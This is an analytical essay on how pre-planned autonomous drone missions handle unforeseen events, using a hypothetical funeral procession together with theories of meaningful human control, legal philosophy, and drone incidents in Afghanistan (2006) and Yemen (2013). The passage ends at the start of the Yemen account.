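# Unforeseen events in pre-planned autonomous drone missions

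## How a pre-planned drone mission works and who controls it

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Somebody on the ground may steer it by radio, but most commercial drones also carry an autopilot, a small computer that can follow a stored route. Mapping firms, farmers, parcel carriers and armies use drones this way. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a short note from the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes automatic drones from autonomous ones. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot must be able to take over if something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone must handle such events by itself, using artificial intelligence.

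An unforeseen event here means any situation that the mission's instructions do not cover, including one that somebody could easily have predicted. Such events are difficult to handle when an automatic drone flies with no remote pilot following it, because nobody is there to supply the missing instructions.

### One survey flight, from planning to landing

A surveyor who wants aerial photographs of a village and the fields around it starts on a laptop, in a program called a ground station. Harlock's *Mission Planning*, the manual for one such program, describes the usual steps. The surveyor clicks the corners of the area on a map, then chooses an altitude, the overlap between neighbouring photographs and the angle of the flight strips. The program computes a back-and-forth route with as few turns as possible and sends it to the drone.

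That route is a list of waypoints. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a waypoint as a latitude, longitude, altitude, and a time or speed at which the aircraft should pass. Each waypoint has a flight behaviour (take off, fly past, loiter, land) and perhaps a task, such as taking a picture. Once the aircraft has reached a waypoint and finished any task there, it goes on to the next. According to an older version of *Mission Mode*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, the drone flies in a straight line between two waypoints and plans no other path. A surveyor who wants a curved route has to add more waypoints.

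The plan also sets where the drone may not go. The surveyor draws a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, and can mark smaller no-fly areas inside it, such as around a place of worship. PX4 checks the mission against these boundaries when the surveyor uploads it and again just before the flight. If the route crosses one, the mission will not start and the aircraft holds its position, according to PX4's *Mission Mode (Fixed-Wing)*. PX4 only compares the route with the boundaries the surveyor drew, so a route through an area the surveyor forgot to mark will still pass this check.

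Somebody must then authorise the flight. For a civilian survey, this is normally the operator, acting within the regulator's permission. Most commercial drones in the United States still may not leave the sight of a pilot or a chain of observers unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The agency has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that aerial surveying would fall under the rule's permit for lower-risk work, which would limit aircraft weight, fleet size and the population density of the area below. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). A pilot can use the drone's camera and instruments to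 supervise it when it is beyond sight.

In an army, several people share the authorisation. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) mentions the commander who plans the mission, the officer who briefs it and the soldiers who carry it out, each of whom makes the previous order more precise or redirects it.

Once in the air, the village drone can correct for wind and slow down before a turn, but it changes little else by itself. More capable designs can do more without human input. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical unarmed military surveillance drone that works out its own route between the places on its list and circles a building to see it from several sides. If someone jams its radio, it flies back to the launch point before its power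 runs out. Its autonomy is limited to reaching a place and getting a good view of it, and the two soldiers who operate it decide whether anyone should be filming there.

### Contingencies and their fallbacks

Engineers call a foreseeable disturbance of the mission a contingency and assign it a fallback, a behaviour such as hovering, landing or returning that the drone switches to when it cannot or should not continue. Müller and Bauer describe software that does this in *Automated Mission Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Critical Events*. A safety monitor reads the flight and system data and classifies the situation as normal or abnormal. If it is abnormal, a second program, the contingency manager, takes over from the mission and starts a response from a catalogue. The drone may continue, divert and return to its route, abandon the mission and land at a safe site, or ask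 a human operator for support. The operator has to assign responses to events by hand at the design stage. People also decide before the flight which event takes priority if two happen together.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* shows what such a catalogue contains in practice. These are the entries that matter most to a survey flight:

| Event | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | No data connection with the ground station for longer than a set time | Operator's choice, including hold, return, land, or no action |
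| Low battery | Charge below set levels, or only just enough flight time left to get home | In the recommended setting, return; land at once at the lowest level |
| Loss of satellite positioning | Position estimate becomes invalid | Return if possible, otherwise land, otherwise simply descend |
| Other aircraft | Position reports from the other aircraft | Operator's choice, including warn, hold, return or land |
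| High wind | Wind speed above a set limit | None by default; operator may choose to warn, hold, return or land |
| Leaving the permitted area | Drone crosses the geofence | Operator's choice, including warn, hold, return or land |

Fixed obstacles such as trees and masts are harder to avoid because they send no position reports, so the drone needs its own sensors to avoid them. PX4's fallbacks are not unusual, and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has similar ones. Its manual page *Battery Failsafe* gives the operator much the same options for a low battery: no action, land, or return to launch.

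Most PX4 failsafes begin with a short hold, so that the user has time to see what is happening and override the response. This assumes that the user is watching. The assumption is clearest in the fallback for lost link, the loss of the radio connection between a drone and its operator, which exists because the designers expected a person at the other end. An operator who wants the drone to fly its whole mission without a radio connection has to disable that fallback, which PX4 allows for chosen flight modes. Otherwise the drone will turn for home soon after the connection is lost. The setting is reasonable, but it removes the only failsafe in the table that responds to the absence of a person.

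Fallbacks also depend on where the drone is. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which, as a last resort, the drone deliberately crashes into the sea to protect the workers and turbines. The same fallback would be reckless over a disaster area, where nobody knows of a safe place to crash.

The rest of PX4's list covers motors, parachutes, the identification transmitter and the aircraft's tilt. The list also includes wind and other aircraft, which are outside the machine but threaten the flight. No entry concerns people or events on the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues want future systems to go further and replan when, for example, a road accident brings a crowd under the flight path or people turn up where the drone should drop its cargo. This would help, but their concern is the risk of injury, and a drone can wrong the people below without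 endangering them. Steen and colleagues point out that even an unarmed drone can disturb villagers and seem threatening if it flies too low over their village.

So a morally important event can occur without triggering any response from the drone. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the example of a surveillance drone that meets a funeral procession on a route that avoids sacred buildings. The battery is charged, the position is good and the drone is inside its geofence, so the camera keeps taking pictures of the mourners, although nobody decided that it should. This is a moral gap, meaning a morally important choice that no person has made and that the machine's behaviour settles anyway.

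A drone may have no automatic response even to an ordinary physical hazard such as bad weather. In *Unexpected Weather In-Flight*, a draft page in the manual of the drone company DroneUp, Lamprecht warns that weather beyond the aircraft's limits may destroy it or do significant damage to people and property. Under the heading for automatic responses, the page says, "No failsafe behavior exists for this condition." A person has to recognize the bad weather from an updated weather report, the drone's camera or an observer's call. The aircraft breaks off its mission and flies back around the no-fly areas only after the pilot announces the problem aloud, selects "Return to Home" and confirms the choice in a pop-up window. The return flight is automatic, but in bad weather only a person can start it. That may be adequate for a company whose pilots watch every flight, but on an unsupervised mission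 the same drone would continue into the storm.

### Control before the flight and control during it

DroneUp's pilot has real-time control, which means following the mission and being able to change it as it happens. The surveyor who draws a geofence has prior control, which means deciding before the mission what the drone may do. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues applies both to one surveillance drone. Under real-time control, a person sees civilians on camera, weighs their privacy against a thorough search, and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher. Under prior control, a person sets a rule before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows it. This rule works only if the drone can detect civilians.

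Real-time control uses current information, provided that enough of it reaches the person, but may leave little time to think. Prior control allows plenty of time to think, but the information gets worse the longer the gap between the decision and the event. The chapter advises using both, making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) draws a similar line for weapons, between control by design and a "finger on the button" during the operation. A live connection to a person does not guarantee that the person is making the decisions, however. The paper cites a caution from the United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who approves by reflex whatever strikes the system recommends exercises little judgment, if any.

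Prior control does not have to specify every action. In goal-based control, the person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions, much as a driver enters a destination and the navigation system finds the route. The person then has to understand how the machine turns goals into actions. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass treat precise instructions and broad goals as two ends of a continuum, and the waypoint survey is close to the precise-instruction end.

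Despite the advice to combine the two forms of control, the same paper gives four reasons for giving up real-time control. The machine may have no usable connection because it is underground, underwater or being jammed by an enemy. The mission may require radio silence, since a transmission can reveal the machine's location. Events may move too fast for a person, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. Finally, there may be too many machines for the available people, as with a swarm. This last reason is also the strongest in civilian work. Nagarajan and colleagues expect, on economic grounds, that one remote pilot will be responsible for many cargo drones. Under the proposed American rule, a "flight coordinator" could monitor several drones at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*.

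Whether a drone can still contact its operator depends on why it is acting alone. When there are too many drones to supervise or events move too fast, the radio link may still work, but the operator lacks the attention or time to use it. A jammed drone cannot reach anyone, and a drone ordered to stay silent cannot transmit without revealing itself. Jamming and ordered silence therefore produce a fully set-and-forget system, which receives its instructions, takes off, and sends nothing back to its operator while it acts.

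The usual test of whether people control such a machine is meaningful human control, which means that they have enough control to make the morally important decisions and answer for them. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and governments word the requirement in different ways. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues has a strict version, in which people make all decisions that affect human values such as safety and privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that somebody made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew chose. The case of a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of engine noise is less clear, and the chapter leaves the boundary to expert judgement. The strict version also requires that people have the time and information to decide. A self-driving car fails this requirement if it suddenly hands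 control to its driver in a dangerous situation, and the driver is then left to take the blame for the car's design.

Real-time control depends on situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what is happening now around the machine. van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass include the ethical and legal features of the scene as well as the physical ones, so a pilot who sees forty people on a road but does not realise that they are mourners has only partial situation awareness. The 2023 chapter reports a small trial in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a simulated search mission in virtual reality, with robots as teammates. Participants felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Several also objected to having to approve many of its actions. A simulation with eight people is weak evidence, but the two complaints conflict,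 and the researchers suggested better prior control to resolve this. Prior control requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine before launch the morally important situations the machine may meet.

### Three answers to an unforeseen event

The 2023 chapter sorts possible remedies for unforeseen events into three groups. One is to limit the mission to conditions in which such events are unlikely. The chapter's example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use its automatic mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The village survey might be limited to a greater height or to an hour when the roads are empty, but the drone could not then do any work outside those limits.

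Another answer is to let the machine respond. The chapter describes a hypothetical surveillance drone that would use a computational model of morality to choose the right height over people without being briefed. In 2023 the chapter called this technology immature, and it acknowledges that some critics consider moral decisions by machines incompatible with meaningful human control, however good those decisions are. It also describes a more modest design, in which the software only recognises that a scene is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person.

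That modest design already relies on the remaining answer, the handover, in which the machine passes a decision to a person during the mission. This keeps the moral choice with people, but someone must be ready to make that choice, with enough time and situation awareness to choose well. A handover also needs a radio link, so a drone that has lost its link or must not transmit can only hover, land, turn back or fly on, as its operator arranged before launch.

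## The funeral procession on the planned route

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a person at a base who instructs a drone to photograph a village from the air, flying low along a predetermined route that avoids sacred buildings. At that point, the person has a mental model of the village, its sacred buildings and a route around them. The decision to avoid those buildings is a moral one, and a human makes it before take-off. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that the person has meaningful human control if the mental model accurately reflects what the drone encounters, even though nobody monitors the flight.

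They then suppose that the drone encounters a funeral procession along the route, for which the person gave no instructions. They write that this "would indicate errors in Anticipatory Awareness", which could cause a loss of meaningful human control. They do not describe what the drone does next, but it has only a route to follow, so it presumably flies on.

This diagnosis follows because prior control depends on whether the person imagined the right situations before launch. Anticipatory awareness covers all the morally important aspects of a possible future situation, including how the machine will behave in it. It goes beyond the short-range prediction that psychologists already include in situation awareness, such as working out where a moving object is heading. A planner can't extrapolate a funeral from an empty road and has to imagine it.

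The paper requires the planner to be able to anticipate "all moral risks in the space of possible scenarios", and concedes that this is nearly impossible in an unpredictable environment. It also infers a failure of imagination from a missing instruction, but the planner may have thought of funerals and decided to leave them out.

None of this requires advanced software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that people can lose control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and a drone that follows waypoints is simpler still.

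### Five patterns of control

Prior control is one of van Diggelen and colleagues' five patterns of meaningful human control. The patterns differ in when people exercise control, how many people or machines share it, and whether people specify actions or goals.

In the simplest pattern, one person controls the machine in real time, either by steering it or by supervising it and stepping in when necessary. This requires situation awareness, a dependable connection and events slow enough for a human to react to, but the machine needs no artificial intelligence. Someone flying a small quadcopter over the village this way could see the procession on the screen and steer away, if they recognised it as a funeral.

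Distributed real-time control divides the same work among a team. One example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. Its pilot and sensor operator sit together at a ground station and often work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. The team needs a full understanding of the situation even though no one member does, so its members have to communicate well. Otherwise the analyst might know about a burial that day while the pilot sees only a crowd.

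Prior control relies on foresight instead of the connection. The machine only has to follow a precise plan, but the environment must be predictable enough for the plan to fit hours or even days later. Shortening the period that the planner has to predict can make this easier. The makers of the Harpy, an anti-radar weapon, did this by limiting its search to two hours.

Under goal-based control, the operator might tell the drone to photograph the village without disturbing worship. Besides anticipatory awareness, the operator must then understand how the machine turns goals into actions, which the authors call system understanding. The machine needs a planner and, ideally, some way to explain its choices. To show how hard system understanding can be, the authors use *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that kill people whose faces match an uploaded picture. A user would have to know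 what the drone does when its target is surrounded by bystanders, looks like someone else, or has a partly hidden face. The authors think it unlikely that any user could know all this and conclude that the weapon is not sufficiently controllable.

A village drone with a goal about worship would raise a milder version of the same problem, because its operator would have to know whether the software treats a line of people walking along a road as worship. This is a good example of the "morally significant classifications" that *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) includes among the things people and institutions must control.

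The remaining pattern is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task, communicate when they need to and work apart when they can. In the paper's hypothetical example, two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots search a house. One robot finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. A drone that worked like this would recognize that the procession might matter and ask a person. The people need justified trust in the machine, which takes time to build, and they have to stay ready to take part. The machine needs to grasp what its teammates know and expect. According to the paper, published in 2025, machines could not yet do this well enough.

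The five patterns are a selection from 27 possible combinations, with three settings each for what people control, when they control it and who does so. The paper presents no pattern as best in general, but it recommends choosing a more complex one only for a compelling reason, because complexity makes the system harder to build and test and responsibility harder to assign.

This advice is hard to apply over the village. Jamming or radio silence is a reason to choose prior control, while an unpredictable setting with high moral risk is a reason to keep a person involved in real time. A planner who faces both has no good pattern to choose unless the mission can wait.

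### What the drone could do

Suppose the drone is an ordinary multirotor with a downward-facing camera, and the procession is directly ahead. The drone has at least five options.

| Option | Privacy | Distress | Safety | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at low altitude | Records mourners at close range | Noise and a visible drone disturb the ceremony | A failure could drop the drone on the crowd | Full survey, on time |
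| Climb | Faces are harder to identify, but mourners remain in the pictures | Less noise | Same crowd below, and a greater chance of meeting other aircraft | Less detail |
| Divert | Mourners leave the picture, but other households may enter it | Low for the mourners | Leaves the route that the planner checked for obstacles | Missing strip of photographs |
| Hover | Long exposure if the camera keeps recording | The drone may seem to be watching the funeral | Drains the battery near a crowd | Delay |
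| Go home | Recording stops if the camera does | Low, unless the way back crosses the procession | Less time over people | Rest of the survey lost |

When nobody is monitoring the flight, hovering only prolongs the disturbance. Returning home seems the most cautious option, but its consequences depend on what the survey is for. A land registry can repeat the flight next week. But if a relief team needs the photographs to find houses cut off by a flood, turning back could harm people who have nothing to do with the funeral.

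In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues count decisions not to act, or to pass the decision to someone else, as moral decisions. By that definition, every row of the table is a moral choice. The drone will do one of these things even if nobody has thought about it, so a default setting also favors either the mourners or the users of the photographs.

It may also be impossible to calculate the right default. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses choices in which the reasons make neither option better, nor the two equally good, such as Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. The choice between protecting the mourners' privacy and completing the map may be of this kind. If so, better sensors and more computing power would not reveal the right default, because the reasons do not determine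 one.

Kozlovski describes two ways to choose in such cases. One is to adopt a more precise version of the standard, even if the selection is arbitrary. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open how designers of autonomous systems should deal with the problem. Both methods, however, require somebody to adopt a standard or commit to an option, so a factory setting that no one has considered as such a choice is not enough.

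### When there is a moral gap

If no person has chosen between these options, the procession exposes a gap in moral decision-making, and it is unclear who must answer for the result. An operator may owe the mourners an explanation for the drone's photographs, even though nobody decided to take them.

An operator who has thought about weddings, markets and funerals might write a rule that the drone must climb whenever a crowd gathers below. A drone that follows this rule over the procession carries out a human decision, even if a poor one. Another drone might climb only because an engineer wanted it to keep clear of moving objects. The mourners get the same result, but the second drone leaves a moral gap because no person has weighed their interests against the survey.

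Whether there is a gap therefore depends partly on why the instructions do not mention funerals. The planner may have missed something foreseeable, since villages hold funerals and a telephone call might have revealed the date of the next one. In that case, the diagnosis by van Diggelen and colleagues is correct, because better anticipatory awareness would have prevented the gap.

A different planner considers that the drone might encounter a funeral, judges the chance small and lets it fly the route anyway. The uploaded instructions are the same as the careless planner's, but this planner understood the risk accurately and chose to accept it. There is therefore no moral gap, although the choice may still have been wrong. A record of the instructions alone would not distinguish the two planners, which is a reason to also record the risks that an operator has considered and accepted.

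Some events are not foreseeable in any useful sense. For example, after a drone takes off, villagers might hear on the radio that a national leader has died and come out to mourn in the road. The planner could not reasonably have been expected to imagine this, but the plan still has a moral gap. More careful thought about funerals would not have closed it, but a general instruction about crowds or a person with a working radio link to the drone might have.

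The boundary between these cases depends on how one describes the event and how many flights one considers. Anybody could have foreseen a crowd, though not that it would be mourning that leader on that morning. Suppose that a village has twelve funerals a year, each with a one-hour procession, and that a one-hour survey takes place at a random time in a ten-hour working day. The chance of a funeral that day is about one in thirty, and the chance that the procession and survey overlap if there is one is about one in five. The survey would then meet a procession about once in 150 flights. A person who flies once might reasonably dismiss that risk, but a company that makes 150 such flights a year should expect to meet about one procession, so its manual should mention them.

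### Whether a rule about buildings covers a procession

Philosophers of law have long asked how to apply general instructions to cases their makers did not consider. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains that every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is always correct. The lawgiver therefore provides for most cases, knowing that there will be exceptions. When an exception arises, it is right to correct the law as the lawgiver would if he were present, and as he would have written it had he thought of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the flexible lead ruler that some masons used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

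Van Diggelen and colleagues trace the missing instruction to an error in the planner's awareness. Aristotle instead places the defect in the nature of human action, so that neither the law nor the lawgiver need be at fault. On his view, a planner could do everything well and still need somebody to correct the plan later, which a set-and-forget flight does not allow.

Software might instead try to make the correction by working out what the operator would have wanted, but Aristotle's text probably does not support giving it that authority. Beever (2004) argues in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* that many readers are wrong to think Aristotle lets judges depart from a law whenever it would produce injustice, because this reading conflicts with other things he wrote. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle contrasts an arbitrator, who goes by equity, with a judge, who goes by the law. In the *Politics*,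 he warns against changing laws lightly and thinks it better to leave some errors alone. The same caution applies to a drone. If it departs from its plan whenever its software finds an exception, the operator can no longer predict the flight, which prior control requires.

Aristotle's test also assumes that there is something the lawgiver would have said. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives a reason to doubt this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*. He argues that people who make rules do not know all the combinations of facts that the future may bring, and that their aims are therefore partly unsettled.

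His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its makers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and decided that peace in the park was worth keeping these out. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The makers never considered whether to give up a little quiet for the child's pleasure, so whoever settles the question now has to make a new choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

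The operator's rule, "avoid sacred buildings", does not literally cover a funeral procession on a road, but its purpose might. The purpose covers the procession if the operator wanted to spare the villagers' religious feelings, but not if the concern was that a falling drone might damage an old roof. The drone cannot determine which purpose applies because it received only a list of coordinates, without the rule or the reason for it.

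Even if the purpose was respect for religion, Hart's point applies, because the operator has not decided how much of the survey to give up for it or whether climbing would be respectful enough. An operator asked after the flight may sincerely report what they "would have wanted", but may be deciding it for the first time.

Purpose can matter even where the wording of a rule seems clear. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Fuller imagined patriots wanting to put a military truck there as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. A drone operator faces the same problem when a planned route avoids a chapel that has since become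 a grain store. Keeping to the route may mean missing photographs that somebody needs.

A broader rule, such as never flying within 200 metres of a group of people, might avoid this interpretation, but it would cover a market, a harvest and a football match as well as the procession. Hart warns that such rigid rules settle future cases "in the dark". He thinks fixed rules work best where one consideration nearly always outweighs the others, as in the rule against killing. That makes a ban on landing on people a good candidate for a rule fixed in advance, but not the balance between mourners' privacy and a useful map, which changes with the circumstances. The law often handles such matters by requiring reasonable care. People judge on the spot what that involves, and a court can correct them later, but an unsupervised drone has nobody there to make that judgment.

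### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the most influential philosophical account of such control, sets out two necessary conditions. They separate how the machine responds from what the people behind it understand, which the funeral example combines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognize that others may have legitimate moral reactions to that person because of what the system does. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine.

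Tracking depends on what would happen if things were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows the danger of ignoring this. It gave good results, but it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

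A survey drone that happens to disturb nobody on a quiet day behaves acceptably, but it would have flown the same route in the same way if a funeral procession had been on the road. So even on quiet days, it fails to track the reason for leaving mourners alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, and distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to serve its passenger's plan of getting home safely. Likewise, the drone tracks the operator's reason for each turn but not the respect for the villagers that shaped the route.

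Tracing might succeed on the same flight if the operator knows that the drone cannot recognise a funeral, knows what low flight is like for people below and accepts that the mourners may be angry with them. That operator would satisfy both parts of the condition. Tracing would fail if the programmers knew about the limitation but assumed that the operator would deal with it, while the operator overestimated the drone. Nobody would then have both the necessary understanding and a sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracing as a way to prevent harm as well as to find a responsible person afterwards, since someone who understands the limitation and feels responsible for it has a reason to act before launch.

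Because both conditions are necessary, a drone that fails to track is outside meaningful human control even if its operator understands it perfectly. Van Diggelen and colleagues reach the same verdict on the procession, but for a different reason. The tracking condition also allows more remedies, because a system can track better without becoming more intelligent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the environment so that hard cases seldom arise, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. In the village, this would mean agreeing on a flight time with the residents and cancelling the flight if they report a funeral. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a related policy called boxed autonomy, in which a person confines the system to an operational box.

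*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contains the complaint that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their abilities in order to satisfy a control requirement. Limits of this kind may be a serious disadvantage in a battle, but for most village surveys they mean a conversation and an occasional postponement.

A flight can meet the tracking condition and still be morally unacceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons. By the same logic, an operator who knows about the funeral and sends the drone over it anyway controls the result but is behaving badly.

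### Two operators and one procession

Suppose Anna and Ben each use a drone to survey one of two similar villages. They prepare with equal care and give their drones equivalent instructions, and neither thinks of funerals. Only Ben's drone encounters a funeral procession. Does this mean that only Anna had control?

The paper by van Diggelen and colleagues supports two answers. They write that a person exercises control if their mental model accurately reflects the situations the drone actually faces. By that standard, Anna had control, but Ben may have lost it because his model did not reflect what his drone faced. They also write that the procession would "indicate" an error, which suggests the error already existed. In that case, Anna made the same error, but nothing exposed it.

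If Anna had control and the other operator did not, then control depends on luck, because neither did or knew anything that the other did not. The authors value meaningful human control as a condition for holding people accountable, and it seems unfair for accountability to depend on when a stranger's funeral takes place. The test would also be useless before launch, because a commander would have to wait until the flight was over to learn whether it was under meaningful control. Since the drone sends nothing back, Anna would find out only when she looked at the photographs.

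Control over an outcome can depend on luck. If two drivers take the same bend at the same speed and only one hits ice, only that driver loses control of the car. A defender could accept this, but van Diggelen and colleagues want requirements that engineers can design for and test in advance, and an outcome that depends on chance cannot be one.

The tracking condition avoids the asymmetry. Neither Anna's drone nor Ben's would have responded to a procession, so neither operator had full control. Applied strictly, though, the condition would put nearly every set-and-forget machine outside meaningful human control, since there is always some morally important event it would not respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask for a reasonable threshold of responsiveness that depends on the purpose and the setting, which means someone has to decide which events a machine may miss.

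The best defence of prior control makes it depend on reasonable foresight. Anna and Ben had control if their instructions dealt with everything a careful person in their position would have anticipated. An assessor can apply this test before launch, and it treats the two alike. It also fits the paper's requirement, in its discussion of goal-based control, that an operator understand how the system would behave in all *likely* scenarios. If careful planners would have thought of funerals, both operators lacked control, and Anna was lucky that it did not matter; otherwise, both had control.

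The second result means that Ben had meaningful human control over a flight that photographed a funeral, although nobody had decided that it should. Meaningful human control could then exist alongside a moral gap. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues rules this out because it requires humans to make all the moral decisions. A defender of reasonable foresight has to give up that requirement or restrict it to decisions that people could have been expected to foresee.

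Ben may have planned with reasonable care even if nobody made the decision about the mourners, so it seems clearer to treat the two questions separately. Baum and colleagues, who write about AI agents that carry out long tasks for a person, argue that this person must answer even for an unforeseeable harm if guarding against that type of harm was part of their role, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Luck then affects whether their answer is a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault. On this view, Ben owes the mourners an explanation but may not deserve blame.

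A standard of reasonable foresight also needs a rule for operators who know nothing about the village. They can foresee less than someone who grew up there, so a lenient standard would credit them with control more easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a duty that would prevent this. Before a flight, a pilot has to check whether the aircraft and its systems will allow them to do what they ought to do, and may be responsible for a later accident if they could have checked and did not. For a drone operator, the same duty would include asking someone in the village whether there is a funeral that day.

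## Two processions watched by drone crews: Afghanistan 2006 and Yemen 2013

Anyone following the village survey live would have had to recognise the funeral and decide how to respond. American military crews have faced this task in real operations. In July 2006, people watching drone video from Afghanistan saw what they took to be a funeral, and their commanders held fire. In December 2013, another crew fired on a wedding procession in Yemen. Both aircraft were remotely piloted, and people decided whether to use the missiles, so the two events are evidence of how people act when the decision is theirs.

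### The cemetery in Afghanistan

The 2006 aircraft was an armed Predator, the forerunner of the Reaper, on a reconnaissance flight. A black-and-white picture from its camera shows men standing in several rows on open ground near a vehicle, with gunsight-like brackets around them. NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban* made the picture public that September. Army intelligence officers told the network that it showed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters, including "high-level" leaders. The officers said they had been ready to fire but did not because the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use their weapons, banned attacks on cemeteries.

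The military's own statement was vaguer and gave no reason for the decision not to strike. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, it said that forces had considered an attack and had watched the group "over a significant period of time". They concluded that the men were in a cemetery, probably burying insurgents whom the coalition had killed nearby earlier that day. Commanders then decided not to strike "at that specific location and time". The statement also said that coalition forces held themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies. Motlagh's *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO* reports that the statement drew a contrast with a suicide bombing the day before, which had killed six people at a provincial governor's funeral.

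A written rule therefore probably set the default, but people could still override it. NBC News reported that the military could waive its rules for a sufficiently valuable target. It had done so that June, when commanders bombed a house in Iraq to kill the al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi without knowing who else was inside. Three women died with him. Any airstrike needed approval from at least the regional air operations centre, and a sensitive one could go up to the top combat commander. Somebody in that chain could have sought an exception for the cemetery, but either nobody did or a superior refused.

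The rule may also have been narrower than the outcome suggests. Jack Jacobs, a retired colonel and military analyst, said that the rules generally protected religious sites such as cemeteries and mosques but did not forbid attacks on religious gatherings. If he was right, the mourners were protected because they were standing in a cemetery, and the rule might not have protected the same men as they carried a body along the road to it. Similarly, a drone route that avoids sacred buildings does not protect a procession outside them.

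A machine with the cemetery marked on its map could have followed such a rule without recognising a funeral. A very similar scene later became a test case for software that applies written ethical rules in flight. The people watching in 2006 understood more than the map would have shown, because they connected the rows of men with a battle fought hours earlier. A plan fixed before that battle could not have mentioned this funeral, although a careful planner might have expected burials after any battle.

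Some officers thought the restraint was a mistake. Lieutenant Colonel David Morrison of Army Intelligence said it was frustrating that "those individuals lived to fight another day" and might harm soldiers, civilians or the Afghan government. Commanders told NBC News they had "no regrets". Jacobs defended the rules on political grounds, since the United States was not fighting an all-out war for unconditional surrender. Morrison's complaint is a serious objection to any fixed rule about places, because an enemy who learns the rule can gather where it applies. The military keeps its rules of engagement secret partly for this reason. The complaint is a weaker objection to a decision that ruled out a strike at only one place and time, though NBC News does not mention any attempt to follow the men when they left.

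Almost everything known about the event comes from the military, which first called the release of the picture unauthorised and later said it had given the picture to the journalist. In its statement, the military said only that a funeral was "likely". It is hard for outsiders to confirm that the crew read the scene correctly, because a decision to hold fire doesn't leave wreckage and names for investigators to check, as a strike does.

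### The wedding convoy in Yemen

The fullest account of the Yemen strike is Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014). Its researchers interviewed more than 25 people in Yemen, including eight relatives of the dead and wounded. Two of the relatives had seen the strike. The researchers also studied photographs and video of the aftermath, but the area was too dangerous for them to visit.

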